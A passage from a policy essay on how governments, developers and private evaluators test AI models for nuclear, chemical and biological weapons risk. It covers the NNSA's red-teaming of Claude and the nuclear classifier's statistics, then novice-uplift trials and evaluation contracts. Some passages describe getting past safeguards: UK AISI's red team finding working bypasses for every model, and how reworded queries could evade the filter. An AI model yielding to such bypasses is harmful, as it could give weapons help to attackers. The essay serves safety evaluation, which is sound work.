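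The arguments for openness strongly support disclosing criteria, statistics, most comparisons between products and probably most verdicts. They don't justify disclosing working methods of misuse or answers that would confirm a weapons secret.

### Four points in dispute

The state-only view, the proposals for cleared outsiders and the case for openness disagree on four points.

1. *Whether the test needs secret knowledge.* The state-only view says that it does. Liu takes the classified benchmark as given. Budd and Hickok think that testers can do much valuable work without secrets, and where they are right, there is less need for clearances.

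2. *Whether private bodies can be cleared for it.* Liu would rely on FFRDCs, while Stein and colleagues would clear outside auditors more generally. Supporters of openness gain little from either, because a clearance that lets a tester see a secret also forbids the tester to publish it.

3. *Whether the state is a steady tester.* A state monopoly works only if agencies keep their staff, budgets and instructions from one government to the next. Budd wrote his letter because CAISI's instructions had reportedly changed. FFRDCs would not fully solve this, since they depend on the same department for money and assignments.

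4. *Whether outsiders can rely on a secret result.* The state-only view asks them to trust the responsible official. Liu expects a second cleared tester to make the result more credible. Hickok doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use, and an FFRDC's report would be classified too, so a foreign buyer would have two secret documents to trust instead of one.

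## Nuclear testing, and whether it needs secret knowledge

The government's best case for doing the testing itself is in nuclear weapons, because the law makes secret so much of the information needed to judge a model's answers. The public also knows more about this work than about most classified testing, because Anthropic has described its work with the NNSA in stages. Much of that work needed no secret information, including the part with the weakest published evidence.

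### How the NNSA tested Claude

The NNSA's experts needed a copy of Claude that they could question without sending secrets to Anthropic. Anthropic prepared one with help from its existing partner, Amazon Web Services, Axios reported in November 2024. Amazon sells the US government cloud computing approved for Top Secret material, so a commercial cloud could hold both the model and the testers' conversations with it.

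NNSA staff then spent about a year red teaming the models. Their pilot programme, due to run until February 2025, began with Claude 3 Sonnet and moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024. Axios wrote that it was unclear whether partnerships like this would survive the change of president, but this one continued, and Anthropic announced its next stage in August 2025.

Anthropic has given two start dates. In 2024 it told Axios that the work began in April of that year, and it gave the same month in its 2025 announcement. But its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 dates a "formal partnership" from February 2024. (A system card is the report on abilities and safety tests that a developer publishes with a new model.) The two sides probably reached an agreement in February and started testing in April, since Anthropic released Claude 3 Sonnet only in March and the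 NNSA could hardly have tested the finished model before then. But this is a guess, and it doesn't quite fit the 2025 announcement, which says that the two "partnered" in April.

In ordinary red-teaming, testers give the developer their transcripts, and its engineers study the bad answers and train the model not to repeat them. The NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Opus 4.6 card, so Anthropic's engineers may not know which answers worried the testers, or why. Anthropic needed something more general to work from, which the NNSA wrote.

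### From a list of warning signs to a filter

The NNSA's list of warning signs, written so that Anthropic's team could read it, distinguishes worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a nuclear classifier, an AI filter that labels conversations as concerning or benign. Anthropic compares it to an email spam filter.

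Checking the filter was awkward because each side had something it could not show the other. The NNSA could not hand over secrets, and Anthropic would not hand over its users' conversations. They settled on synthetic prompts, meaning invented ones:

1. The NNSA supplied some example prompts.
2. Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some benign.
3. Anthropic ran these through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA.
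4. The NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier and went round again.

Anthropic found it harder to bridge the gap between a security agency and a private company than to solve the technical problems. The solution is good because it let the judgement of people with security clearances shape the filter without revealing the secrets behind that judgement.

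But the NNSA supplied both the warning signs and the example prompts, and made the final check on the labels. If its staff had left some route to a weapon off the list of warning signs, they could easily have left it out of the examples too, and the classifier would have scored just as well. Anthropic's announcement also doesn't state whether the published scores come from fresh prompts or from ones the team had already used to adjust the classifier, which would inflate the scores.

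### What the test figures imply

Anthropic reported that, on the synthetic prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the nuclear weapons queries, raised no false alarms on benign prompts, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* at first mixed up false positives and false negatives. The corrected article reports that the classifier misclassified 5.2 per cent of the harmful conversations as benign.

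These figures are enough to work out how many of the prompts were harmful, which the announcement leaves out. Every mistake was a missed harmful prompt, so the misses must account for the whole 3.8 per cent of wrong labels. If *h* is the harmful share of the prompts, then

0.052 × *h* = 0.038, so *h* ≈ 0.73.

FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 synthetic prompts. If the test used all of them and we take the total as 300, about 219 were harmful and 81 benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Because the published percentages are rounded, the benign count could be off by about five either way.

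So "zero false positives" means no mistakes on about 81 prompts. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of innocent conversations, the chance that it flags none of 81 benign prompts is (1 − *p*)^81, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is a little under 3.7 per cent. The test therefore shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that the classifier flags fewer than about 1 in 27 innocent conversations. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but 81 prompts are too few to support that.

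A rate of 1 in 27 would matter a great deal in practice, because nearly everyone who asks a chatbot about nuclear topics is harmless. Imagine a million nuclear conversations, of which 100 are real attempts to get help with a weapon. These numbers are invented, since Anthropic has said only that nuclear conversations are rare. At the tested detection rate the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100, and the false alarms would depend entirely on *p*:

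| True false-positive rate | Innocent conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3.7% | about 37,000 | 1 in 390 |
| 1% | about 10,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | about 100 | about half |

A filter with any of these false-alarm rates could plausibly raise no false alarms on 81 benign prompts, though only barely at the highest rate. At the rate in the first row, reviewers would get more false alarms than they could handle, while a filter with the rate in the last row would be excellent. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1 per cent, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

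The detection rate is on firmer ground because the test had far more harmful prompts. Missing 11 out of 219 is consistent with a true miss rate of roughly 3 to 9 per cent. What a miss costs depends on how the company uses the filter. Take someone who rewords a forbidden question ten times, with a 5.2 per cent chance of slipping past each time. If the tries were independent, the chance that at least one would get through is about 41 per cent, which would be poor for a filter meant to block answers. But the same person would almost certainly trip the filter at least once, which is all that a monitor needs in order to bring an account to someone's attention. Anthropic described its classifier as a monitor. (Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a person who found a wording that worked would stick to it.)

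When Anthropic turned the classifier on, it found that the synthetic prompts were not a fair sample of what people ask, although everything above assumes they were.

### What happened with real users

Anthropic deployed the classifier experimentally on a percentage of Claude's traffic. The synthetic prompts had been clearly harmful or clearly harmless, but real conversations were "more complex and surprising". For example, people asked Claude about nuclear weapons when events in the Middle East put them in the news, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations as concerning.

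A second tool, which Anthropic calls hierarchical summarisation, caught the mistakes. It reviews many flagged conversations together, and with that extra context it correctly identified these as discussions of current events.

The true false-positive rate is therefore above zero, as the arithmetic allowed, but Anthropic did not report how far above. It also did not report what share of false alarms the second stage removes, which matters at least as much. If the second stage removed 99 out of every 100, the 37,000 false alarms in the worst row of the table would shrink to 370, which a small team could read. The second stage could also dismiss some real attempts, and Anthropic did not address that in the announcement either.

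As evidence that the classifier catches real misuse, Anthropic described a case involving its own red teamers. Some of them, unaware that the classifier was running, sent Claude deliberately concerning prompts, and the classifier flagged the prompts. This is a decent check that the system was working, but weaker evidence that it would catch a patient adversary, who would try to sound like a student or a reactor engineer.

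### What Anthropic still reports

The Opus 4.6 card of February 2026 has one paragraph on nuclear and radiological risk. In it, Anthropic writes that it runs no nuclear tests of its own, relies on the NNSA, and does not publish the results. The card has about a dozen pages on biological risk, with scores, thresholds and charts.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that Opus 4.6 did not cross CBRN-4, a threshold in its safety policy at the time that covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model would cross it by giving substantial uplift to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. For the nuclear part of this conclusion, Anthropic had only the NNSA's high-level metrics, and readers have nothing to check. Readers also cannot tell from the paragraph whether the NNSA tested Opus 4.6 or only earlier models.

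Later cards have no section on nuclear risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, sets weapons thresholds only for chemical and biological weapons, called CB-1 and CB-2. The new filters it describes include ones for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model, but none for nuclear topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, uses the same two thresholds and also has no nuclear heading in its table of contents.

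The pattern seems to continue with Fable 5.2, released in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) follows the new card's section order, covering biological threats, then autonomy, alignment and hacking, with no nuclear entry. The outline is second-hand evidence, and Mowshowitz writes that he concentrates on what is new, so he may have skipped a nuclear section.

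The missing heading in the system card is weak evidence that the tests have stopped. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic's policy no longer has a nuclear threshold, so its staff have no nuclear verdict to justify there. The change came after a government order against the company in March 2026, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are connected. The NNSA may still be testing every new Claude model, and the classifier may still be running.

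Still, the silence comes at a bad time. The models that Anthropic and the NNSA have publicly identified as tested date from 2024. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, have solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Probably little of what the NNSA learned from testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet applies to a model that can do that.

### Other developers

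Anthropic appears to be the only developer whose models the NNSA is publicly known to have tested for nuclear risk. The company promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum, and a spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier.

OpenAI has had many dealings with the NNSA's laboratories, but none of the published projects tests whether its models reveal nuclear weapons information. The safety study that Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced with the company concerned biological threats. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories…* describes a plan for OpenAI's models to support work on reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. OpenAI researchers with clearances would review how the laboratories used the models and advise on AI safety. NNSA (2025) announced in August that OpenAI's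 reasoning models were running on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer on a classified network, for national-security research. In the last two projects, the government is a customer that wants the model to be useful, which is different from testing what the public version would tell a stranger.

OpenAI did organise a nuclear test of its o1 model itself. It recruited nine specialists in radiological and nuclear topics and let them question a version that it had not trained to refuse. A senior member of the company's national-security team found the nine and screened them for industry and government experience, and they took a 20-question test before starting. So a developer can recruit experts and remove a model's safeguards without the NNSA. But any of the nine who had worked with weapons secrets would presumably still have been bound by the rule against confirming those secrets.

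The NNSA may test other companies' models without announcing it. The agreements that CAISI signed with three other developers in May 2026 would give it an obvious way to do so.

### Can a model reveal a secret it never learned?

Heidy Khlaaf thinks the exercise is misconceived. She is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, and has a background in nuclear safety. According to the institute's summary, she regards Anthropic's promise that Claude won't help build a nuclear weapon as both a magic trick and "security theater". She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, it can't reveal them and the classifier is moot.

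If she is right, we also learn little from the red teaming. The NNSA's experts might question Claude for a year and get nothing dangerous, but that result would not show whether their questions were thorough or the model simply had nothing to find. One remedy would be to train a copy of the model on secret material inside the classified environment and check whether the same questions elicited it. The 2024 White House memorandum called for tests after fine-tuning where appropriate, but neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has described a test of this kind.

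Khlaaf's argument depends on two premises: that the training data contained no secrets and that a model can't go beyond its training data. The first may be false. No developer could lawfully have trained a public model on the NNSA's files, but secrets also appear in public sources. The rule against confirming suspected Restricted Data in published work would make little sense if published work never contained any. A model trained on much of the internet may have been trained on some of these secrets, and nobody at the developer would know which passages were accurate.

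The second premise was always weak, since Howard Morland and John Aristotle Phillips made considerable progress with public material. It has become much harder to defend now that models solve open problems in physics, whose answers nobody had written down for them to learn.

An important part of Khlaaf's argument still holds, however. A problem about black holes can be solved on paper, but some nuclear secrets are measurements, such as the properties of materials in a nuclear explosion. A model can perhaps derive principles and combine published facts, but it can't produce measured data by reasoning alone, so it would have them only if they had leaked. The NNSA's tests are therefore most informative about what a model can work out, and Khlaaf's doubts apply best to secrets it would have to be told.

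The claim that the classifier is moot is also overstated. The classifier is meant to detect people who seem to be trying to develop a weapon, and identifying them is useful even if Claude has no information that would help them.

Anthropic responded to this criticism in the magazine *Wired* in 2025, saying that much of its safety work, including the classifier, is meant to get ahead of future risks. That is a sensible reason to build a filter early, but Anthropic concedes a good deal to Khlaaf by not claiming that the models of 2025 were dangerous. A safeguard against future models also has to be checked against those models as they arrive, so the missing nuclear sections in the 2026 system cards are a problem here too.

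Oliver Stephenson, an AI specialist at the Federation of American Scientists, took the risk more seriously than Khlaaf when he spoke to the same magazine. He could imagine a model helping someone pull together scattered physics papers. But he worried that when the basis for a filter is secret, everyone else has to trust the people who decided what went into it. He wanted Anthropic to explain in more detail which risks it had in mind.

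The classifier's high detection rate measures how often the classifier agreed with labels that the NNSA had approved. It can't reveal gaps in the NNSA's own thinking, so it doesn't resolve his objection. A second team of cleared experts, working from scratch, could look for such gaps. Uncleared critics could at least ask for the list of warning signs, which Anthropic's staff can already read.

Another possible defence is to keep dangerous material out of the training data. This should appeal to anyone who accepts Khlaaf's view of language models. The Frontier Model Forum mentions it as one option but says researchers don't yet know how well it works. A developer could remove whole topics without knowing any secrets, but the model would then be less useful for teaching nuclear engineers. To remove only the dangerous passages, someone would have to know which ones they were.

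### Theft and sabotage

The Frontier Model Forum's way round the secrecy was to study the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian plants instead of weapon design. At its 2025 workshops, held with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, experts named three abilities that could matter in theory:

- piecing together a plant's weak points from scattered public information
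- planning an attack and comparing different versions of it
- deceiving the plant's staff with convincing false messages

None of these is specific to nuclear plants. A tester could study most of them at a dam or a chemical works, and the Forum found it hard to identify nuclear knowledge that would be harmful here on its own, as some biological knowledge can be. It suggested that effort might be better spent on testing and strengthening the plants' defences than on testing models. Plants already have several independent layers of protection, with the strictest around the most dangerous material.

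The Forum's workaround only partly succeeds, as its own update shows. Much of the information about plants' security, weak points and likely attackers is sensitive or classified, depending on the country. If a model guesses the layout of a restricted area at a real plant, only someone who knows the layout can check the guess. This is the same answer-key problem, except that plant operators and their regulators hold the key instead of the NNSA.

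A model's ability to infer a plant's hidden layout is easier to test than its ability to design a weapon. A tester can invent a plant, write the sort of public documents a real one produces, and see how much of the layout the model can infer from them. Because the tester invented the layout, they know the correct answers and can publish the results. This wouldn't work for a bomb, since an invented weapon that obeyed the real physics would be a real design. The Forum plans to develop tests that use no sensitive or classified information, and it thinks nuclear experts can describe credible threats to developers without revealing the details.

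Its emphasis on material suits a terrorist group, which cannot make plutonium or enriched uranium. But a state with its own nuclear industry may be able to make the material, so help with production or design could save it years. Anthropic's old CBRN-4 threshold concerned this kind of user. Secret knowledge is therefore more useful for testing whether a model would help a government than whether it would help the lone bomb-maker who dominates public discussion.

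### Which parts need classified knowledge

The work divides fairly cleanly once it is broken into tasks:

| Task | Does it need classified knowledge? |
| --- | --- |
| Checking whether a model refuses weapons questions | No |
| Measuring its skill at ordinary nuclear physics and engineering | No |
| Marking a detailed answer about weapon design | Yes |
| Confirming that harmless facts have added up to a secret | Yes |
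| Writing the list of warning signs | Yes |
| Building and running a filter from that list | No |
| Measuring how often the filter misses harmful conversations | Partly, to choose realistic examples |
| Measuring how often it flags innocent ones | No |
| Testing help with theft or sabotage at an invented plant | No |
| Testing the same thing at a real plant | Often |

The secret tasks require a few people with rare knowledge, and skill in AI cannot replace them. Others can still benefit from these experts' judgement without learning the secrets, as a company did when it used the NNSA's list to build a working filter.

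The NNSA could also use open tests to decide which models to spend time on. A model that fails at university-level nuclear engineering is unlikely to produce a sound weapon design, so cleared experts need not spend a year on it. But frontier models will soon pass any open test of this sort, if they don't already, and the NNSA won't be able to screen them out this way. More of the remaining uncertainty will then be about how they perform on the secret tasks.

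The classifier's false-positive rate is the figure that most needs better evidence, and measuring it requires no secret knowledge. A university's nuclear engineering department could write 3,000 innocent questions from its own coursework, reactor research and medical physics, add some from journalists and arms-control students, and count how many the classifier flags. Anthropic would only need to give the department access to the classifier.

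## Chemical and biological testing by state institutes and private evaluators

Testers need access to state secrets to grade a model's answers about nuclear warheads, but they can find most of what they need to grade answers about viruses or poisons in a good university library. Chemists and biologists publish most of their research, and many experts work in universities and companies. No law classifies their findings as soon as they are created, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapon designs.

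Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, point out that governments can limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling fissile material, while biological threats start from materials found in nature and need only common laboratory equipment. They think lack of practical skill is one of the main barriers for novices. Private groups can test whether a model supplies that skill, and several have done so without access to classified information.

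### Hazardous but unclassified information

Published science can be dangerous when it is put in a convenient form. A test question that identifies the hardest step in producing a pathogen and includes the answer might help someone who should not have it, even if it is based entirely on journal articles. Such information is unclassified, but the people who hold it choose not to release it.

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group in Massachusetts, keeps much of its testing material private. It has published a paper on its best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, but Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, list three others that are not public. SecureBio's account of its practices says it also keeps some tasks that nobody outside the group sees. It compares a model's scores on these tasks with its scores on the rest, which can show whether the model was previously exposed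 to the test. When SecureBio runs a private test for a developer, it shares summary statistics but no solutions.

The NNSA similarly gives Anthropic high-level metrics on Claude's nuclear answers. SecureBio adopted its arrangement without a secrecy law requiring it, mainly to stop developers from training their models on particular questions.

SecureBio can decide for itself to show a question to any expert it trusts, in any country, or to publish it next year if the danger passes, whereas a classified question can go only to people with a clearance and a need to know. But classification gives stronger protection against a careless or disloyal employee, because someone who leaked SecureBio's questions would probably have broken only a contract.

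### What each kind of test can show

Testers in this field mostly use four methods, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

| Test | What a high score shows | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert question set | The model knows what specialists know | Whether a novice would think to ask |
| Protocol writing and troubleshooting | The model can plan an experiment or explain why one failed | Whether the user could carry out the advice |
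| Red teaming by specialists | A skilled person can get dangerous help from the model | How often an ordinary user would |
| Controlled trial of novices with and without a model | How much more people achieve with the model | How well a harmless task stands in for a weapon |

A controlled trial can take months, by which time developers have usually released something better.

### Question sets, protocols and red teaming

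SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, some with images, about practical laboratory work, especially failed experiments. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), Claude's score on this test rose within a year from below that of world-class virologists to comfortably above it.

The British government published similar findings in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, which draws on two years of testing and covers models released up to October 2025, without naming them. UK AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry. Human experts scored 38 per cent on the biology set and 48 per cent on the chemistry set. Models first beat the biology experts in early 2024, and the best models now score about 60 per cent higher than those experts, which works out at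 roughly 61 per cent of the marks. On biology troubleshooting, they score almost 90 per cent higher, with about 83 per cent of the marks against the experts' 44.

The human scores are easier to beat than "PhD-level" suggests. UK AISI also accepted people with equivalent professional experience, giving four or more years in biosecurity policy as an example. Someone with that background might know a great deal about pathogens but never have had to rescue a failed cell culture. Language models mark the troubleshooting answers, and UK AISI is still working on how to check their marking.

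Writing a protocol, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, is harder than answering a question. UK AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10, and anything below 5 lacks an essential component. It also tested some protocols in a laboratory to check that a good score meant a workable experiment. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. They were weaker at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. They could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to assemble them in the right order.

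Red teaming has given less clear results. In early 2025 some of Anthropic's outside experts thought its newest model knew more about certain aspects of weaponisation, while others found that its attack plans had too many critical failures to succeed. UK AISI's red team has concentrated on getting past safeguards. For every system it has tested, it has found a method that works across a range of forbidden biological requests, though this took 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

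UK AISI says it withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and does not mention official secrecy. It also does not name any security agency as a partner in the chemical and biological work. Intelligence staff may well have helped choose the tasks, but readers don't need to know that to understand the published results. UK AISI also admits that it may underestimate what models can do, partly because it often can't fine-tune them. Developers control that access, even though UK AISI is part of the state.

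### Trials in real laboratories

In 2024, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a biological study with OpenAI that would observe experts carrying out and troubleshooting a safe procedure with the help of GPT-4o. The pilot that Romero-Severson and colleagues later published used novices and a different model, o1. It probably came out of the same partnership, because co-author Tara Harvey appears in the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), an account of the work with OpenAI.

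The researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that handled speech and video. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly instructed them to press a red button that their machines did not have. In the pilot, ten laboratory employees with no hands-on lab experience tried to make bacteria produce proinsulin, a harmless precursor of insulin. Five had o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet.

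Three of the five volunteers with the model succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. If the model made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, which makes the comparison even less clear. Romero-Severson and colleagues claim no more than this. They recommend that such studies record in detail where people fail instead of aiming for statistical significance, and that testers choose a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI.

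*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by their group, Active Site. In the summer of 2025, the group gave 153 people with little laboratory experience 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. The tasks modelled the procedure for building a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a safe stand-in. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet.

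Four people with the models (5.2 per cent) and five without them (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. Many experts had predicted a larger effect, according to Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

Only nine people finished, though, so the main result is imprecise. The data are compatible with models making completion anywhere from a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. The partial results suggest a modest benefit. Among people with models, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The model group also had the higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74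 to 2.62.

The trial's results may already be out of date. In the task that involved copying and joining DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These mistakes came from gaps in the models' knowledge, and the models of late 2026 probably make them less often. A lack of manual skill would be a more lasting obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any AI model.

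In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey (2025) argue that many safety assessments overstate the barrier posed by tacit knowledge, the know-how that people normally pick up through practice, and that relying on this barrier may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. A single success doesn't show how many others tried and failed, but Hong and colleagues' control group gives Brent and McKelvey's view some support, because five novices completed the whole core sequence in eight weeks with no teacher and no AI.

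UK AISI has run its own laboratory studies but published only summaries of them. It reports that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. The first finding doesn't measure uplift, because UK AISI gives no figure for novices without a model. The second might mean only that determined people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. In the Active Site trial, heavier use of the models did not clearly predict success at growing cells. UK AISI hopes to release more of its results, which would be useful because few such trials exist.

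### Trials on paper and on screen

Testers can run larger trials if they judge what people write instead of having them do laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes two early trials of this kind, an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 and an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which teams planned biological attacks. Neither found a statistically significant benefit from AI.

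Later trials found more uplift. UK AISI asked non-experts to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates depends on the internet group's rate, which UK AISI doesn't give. If 10 per cent of that group had succeeded, the odds ratio would imply 34 per cent of the model group. If half had succeeded, it would imply 82 per cent.

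The review also cites *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. Ten participants with backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47, who had science and programming backgrounds, did longer computing tasks. Six of the eight task sets were short-answer or multiple-choice tests, including SecureBio's virology test. A novice can do well on those by copying the model's answers, so part of the measured improvement probably reflects only the model's own accuracy.

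The review suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital work than for physical work, but the largest of these trials complicates that finding. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Amazon and Nemesys Insights in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for imaginary attacks. Some used an unreleased frontier model, some used a search engine, and some started with the search engine and revised their plans with the model the next day. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which had involved AI.

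Amazon and Nemesys had defined uplift as "material" only if, on at least one measure, the improvement was statistically significant and equal to at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

| Field | Model's help rated expert-level | Graders' estimated chance of delivering the weapon | Material uplift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | No |
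| Biological | 19% | 7% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | No |

(The nuclear scenario was about smuggling material, so it avoided secret weapon designs. The estimates in the third column are the lowest of several averages.)

In chemistry, graders rated the model's help expert-level more often than in any other field, yet it didn't make people's plans materially better than a search engine did. Testing only the model would have raised concern about chemical risks. In biology, people working entirely on paper got no material uplift, so whether participants worked on paper or in a laboratory can't fully explain the difference between UK AISI's result and Active Site's. The choice of task and model must also matter.

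Amazon was testing its own product. It reports that it added safeguards after the radiological result and that the model then passed a retest. The paper's totals are also slightly inconsistent. The groups it lists add up to 531 people, and its expert panels add up to 78, while the conclusion gives 67. Neither error seems big enough to change the findings. But nobody carried out the plans, so every estimate of success is an expert's guess.

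### The judgement on Mythos 5.1

All these trials concern whether models can help people with little training, which Anthropic regards as largely settled. In March 2025 it still thought its models could not reliably guide a novice, because the best plan a novice produced with the model's help contained mistakes that would have made it fail. When it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic turned on stronger protections because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with a basic science background. It now treats several models as able to give such people significant help with known chemical or biological weapons.

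For Claude Mythos 5.1, the open question was whether it met the CB-2 threshold, which a model reaches if it would let a well-resourced team do without the rare expertise needed to create a *novel* weapon. Anthropic concluded that it did not. Outside reviewers working from the published evidence agreed that it probably fell short, but thought the evidence was thin for such an important decision.

Most of the evidence came from human judgement, and fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these evaluations. Only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. One automated test, which involved designing RNA sequences, may also have underrated Mythos 5.1 by giving it a smaller budget than the human participants. The humans had two to three hours, while the model had a million tokens. The reviewers priced the tokens at $50 and a suitable scientist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated that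 the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. This estimate is rough, because the reviewers' own prices give a ratio of 6 to 15.

The reviewers' main complaint was that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 for chemical and biological weapons risks, although it had let outsiders examine one for other risks, such as the model acting on its own. A government body might have done such a check in secret, but the public can't give Anthropic credit for a check that wasn't disclosed.

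The reviewers wanted more experts, a larger computing budget and access to unpublished data. Anthropic could arrange all three without asking a government, and none of the problems came from a lack of clearances. More experts may be hard to find, however. Many people can judge whether a novice's protocol would work, but few can judge a new weapon, and some of those few presumably work for defence laboratories. Mueller and Donoughe consider uplift for existing experts the hardest problem to measure.

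### Whom governments hire

CAISI, the US testing unit, has turned to private bodies for much of this expertise. In August 2025, according to NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025), it chose five organisations from which it could order tests:

- Battelle Memorial Institute, a research contractor that also helps run several national laboratories
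- Deloitte Consulting
- Frontier Design Group
- SecureBio
- Signature Science

The agreements can run for five years with a ceiling of $3 million, at most a tenth of what Liu budgeted for the first year of classified hacking tests. Federal Compass' *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA* lists an order worth about $332,000 that SecureBio received in October 2025. Signature Science (2025) offers red teaming by threat experts and laboratory trials of novices. In its call for bids, NIST described the services as commercial and opened them to full competition, which suggests that the state is not the only one able to do this work.

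These documents contain no scores. Anthropic has described one use of government findings. According to its account of early 2025, CAISI and UK AISI both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release, and their analysis informed the risk level Anthropic gave the model.

Two research centres have suggested how CAISI could avoid duplicating companies' work. The *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, advises CAISI to concentrate on risks that could start a pandemic, because developers already run broad and costly sets of biological tests. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* recommends that CAISI test biological design tools, including non-commercial ones, and involve TRAINS, a taskforce that joins several agencies for national-security testing. These tools are AI systems that specialise in areas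 such as proteins and genomes. Testing them seems especially sensible, since a university that releases one is unlikely to have a safety team like Anthropic's.

Britain has also hired outside help. *LLM Bio Benchmarking* (2024), a notice from DSIT, the government department responsible for UK AISI, shows that Deloitte won a £400,000 contract to build automated tests of models' chemical and biological abilities.

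The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models, has gone furthest. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) announces a three-year contract covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, leads the work with SecureBio and SaferAI. GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp are subcontractors. The consortium will write threat scenarios, propose thresholds, build tests and assess frontier models. SecureBio (2026) will fit its virology test into the Commission's system and develop new tests to fill gaps. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*, a post urging people to bid, put the CBRN part of the tender at €1.8 million out of about €9 million.

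The European Commission's *Technical Assistance for AI Safety* says the Commission wants the new tests to be private to it. A public authority can therefore have private groups write and run secret tests, as long as only the questions are secret and the tests don't rely on the state's secret knowledge of weapons. This arrangement looks well suited to biology, but for nuclear weapon design the consortium, like any outsider, would lack the information needed to check the answers.

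The same few evaluators work for several clients. SecureBio works for CAISI, the Commission and the developers. Nemesys works for Amazon and the Commission, and Deloitte firms have contracts on both sides of the Atlantic. SecureBio has also licensed its tests to developers and supplied lists of dangerous topics that they used to filter training data, so it may be evaluating models that it helped to make safer. SecureBio's own *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* complains that access differs between developers, that companies often decide what testers may examine, and that nothing obliges companies to act on the findings. Classifying the tests would solve none of these problems, which are about money and power.

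### Questions only a state can answer

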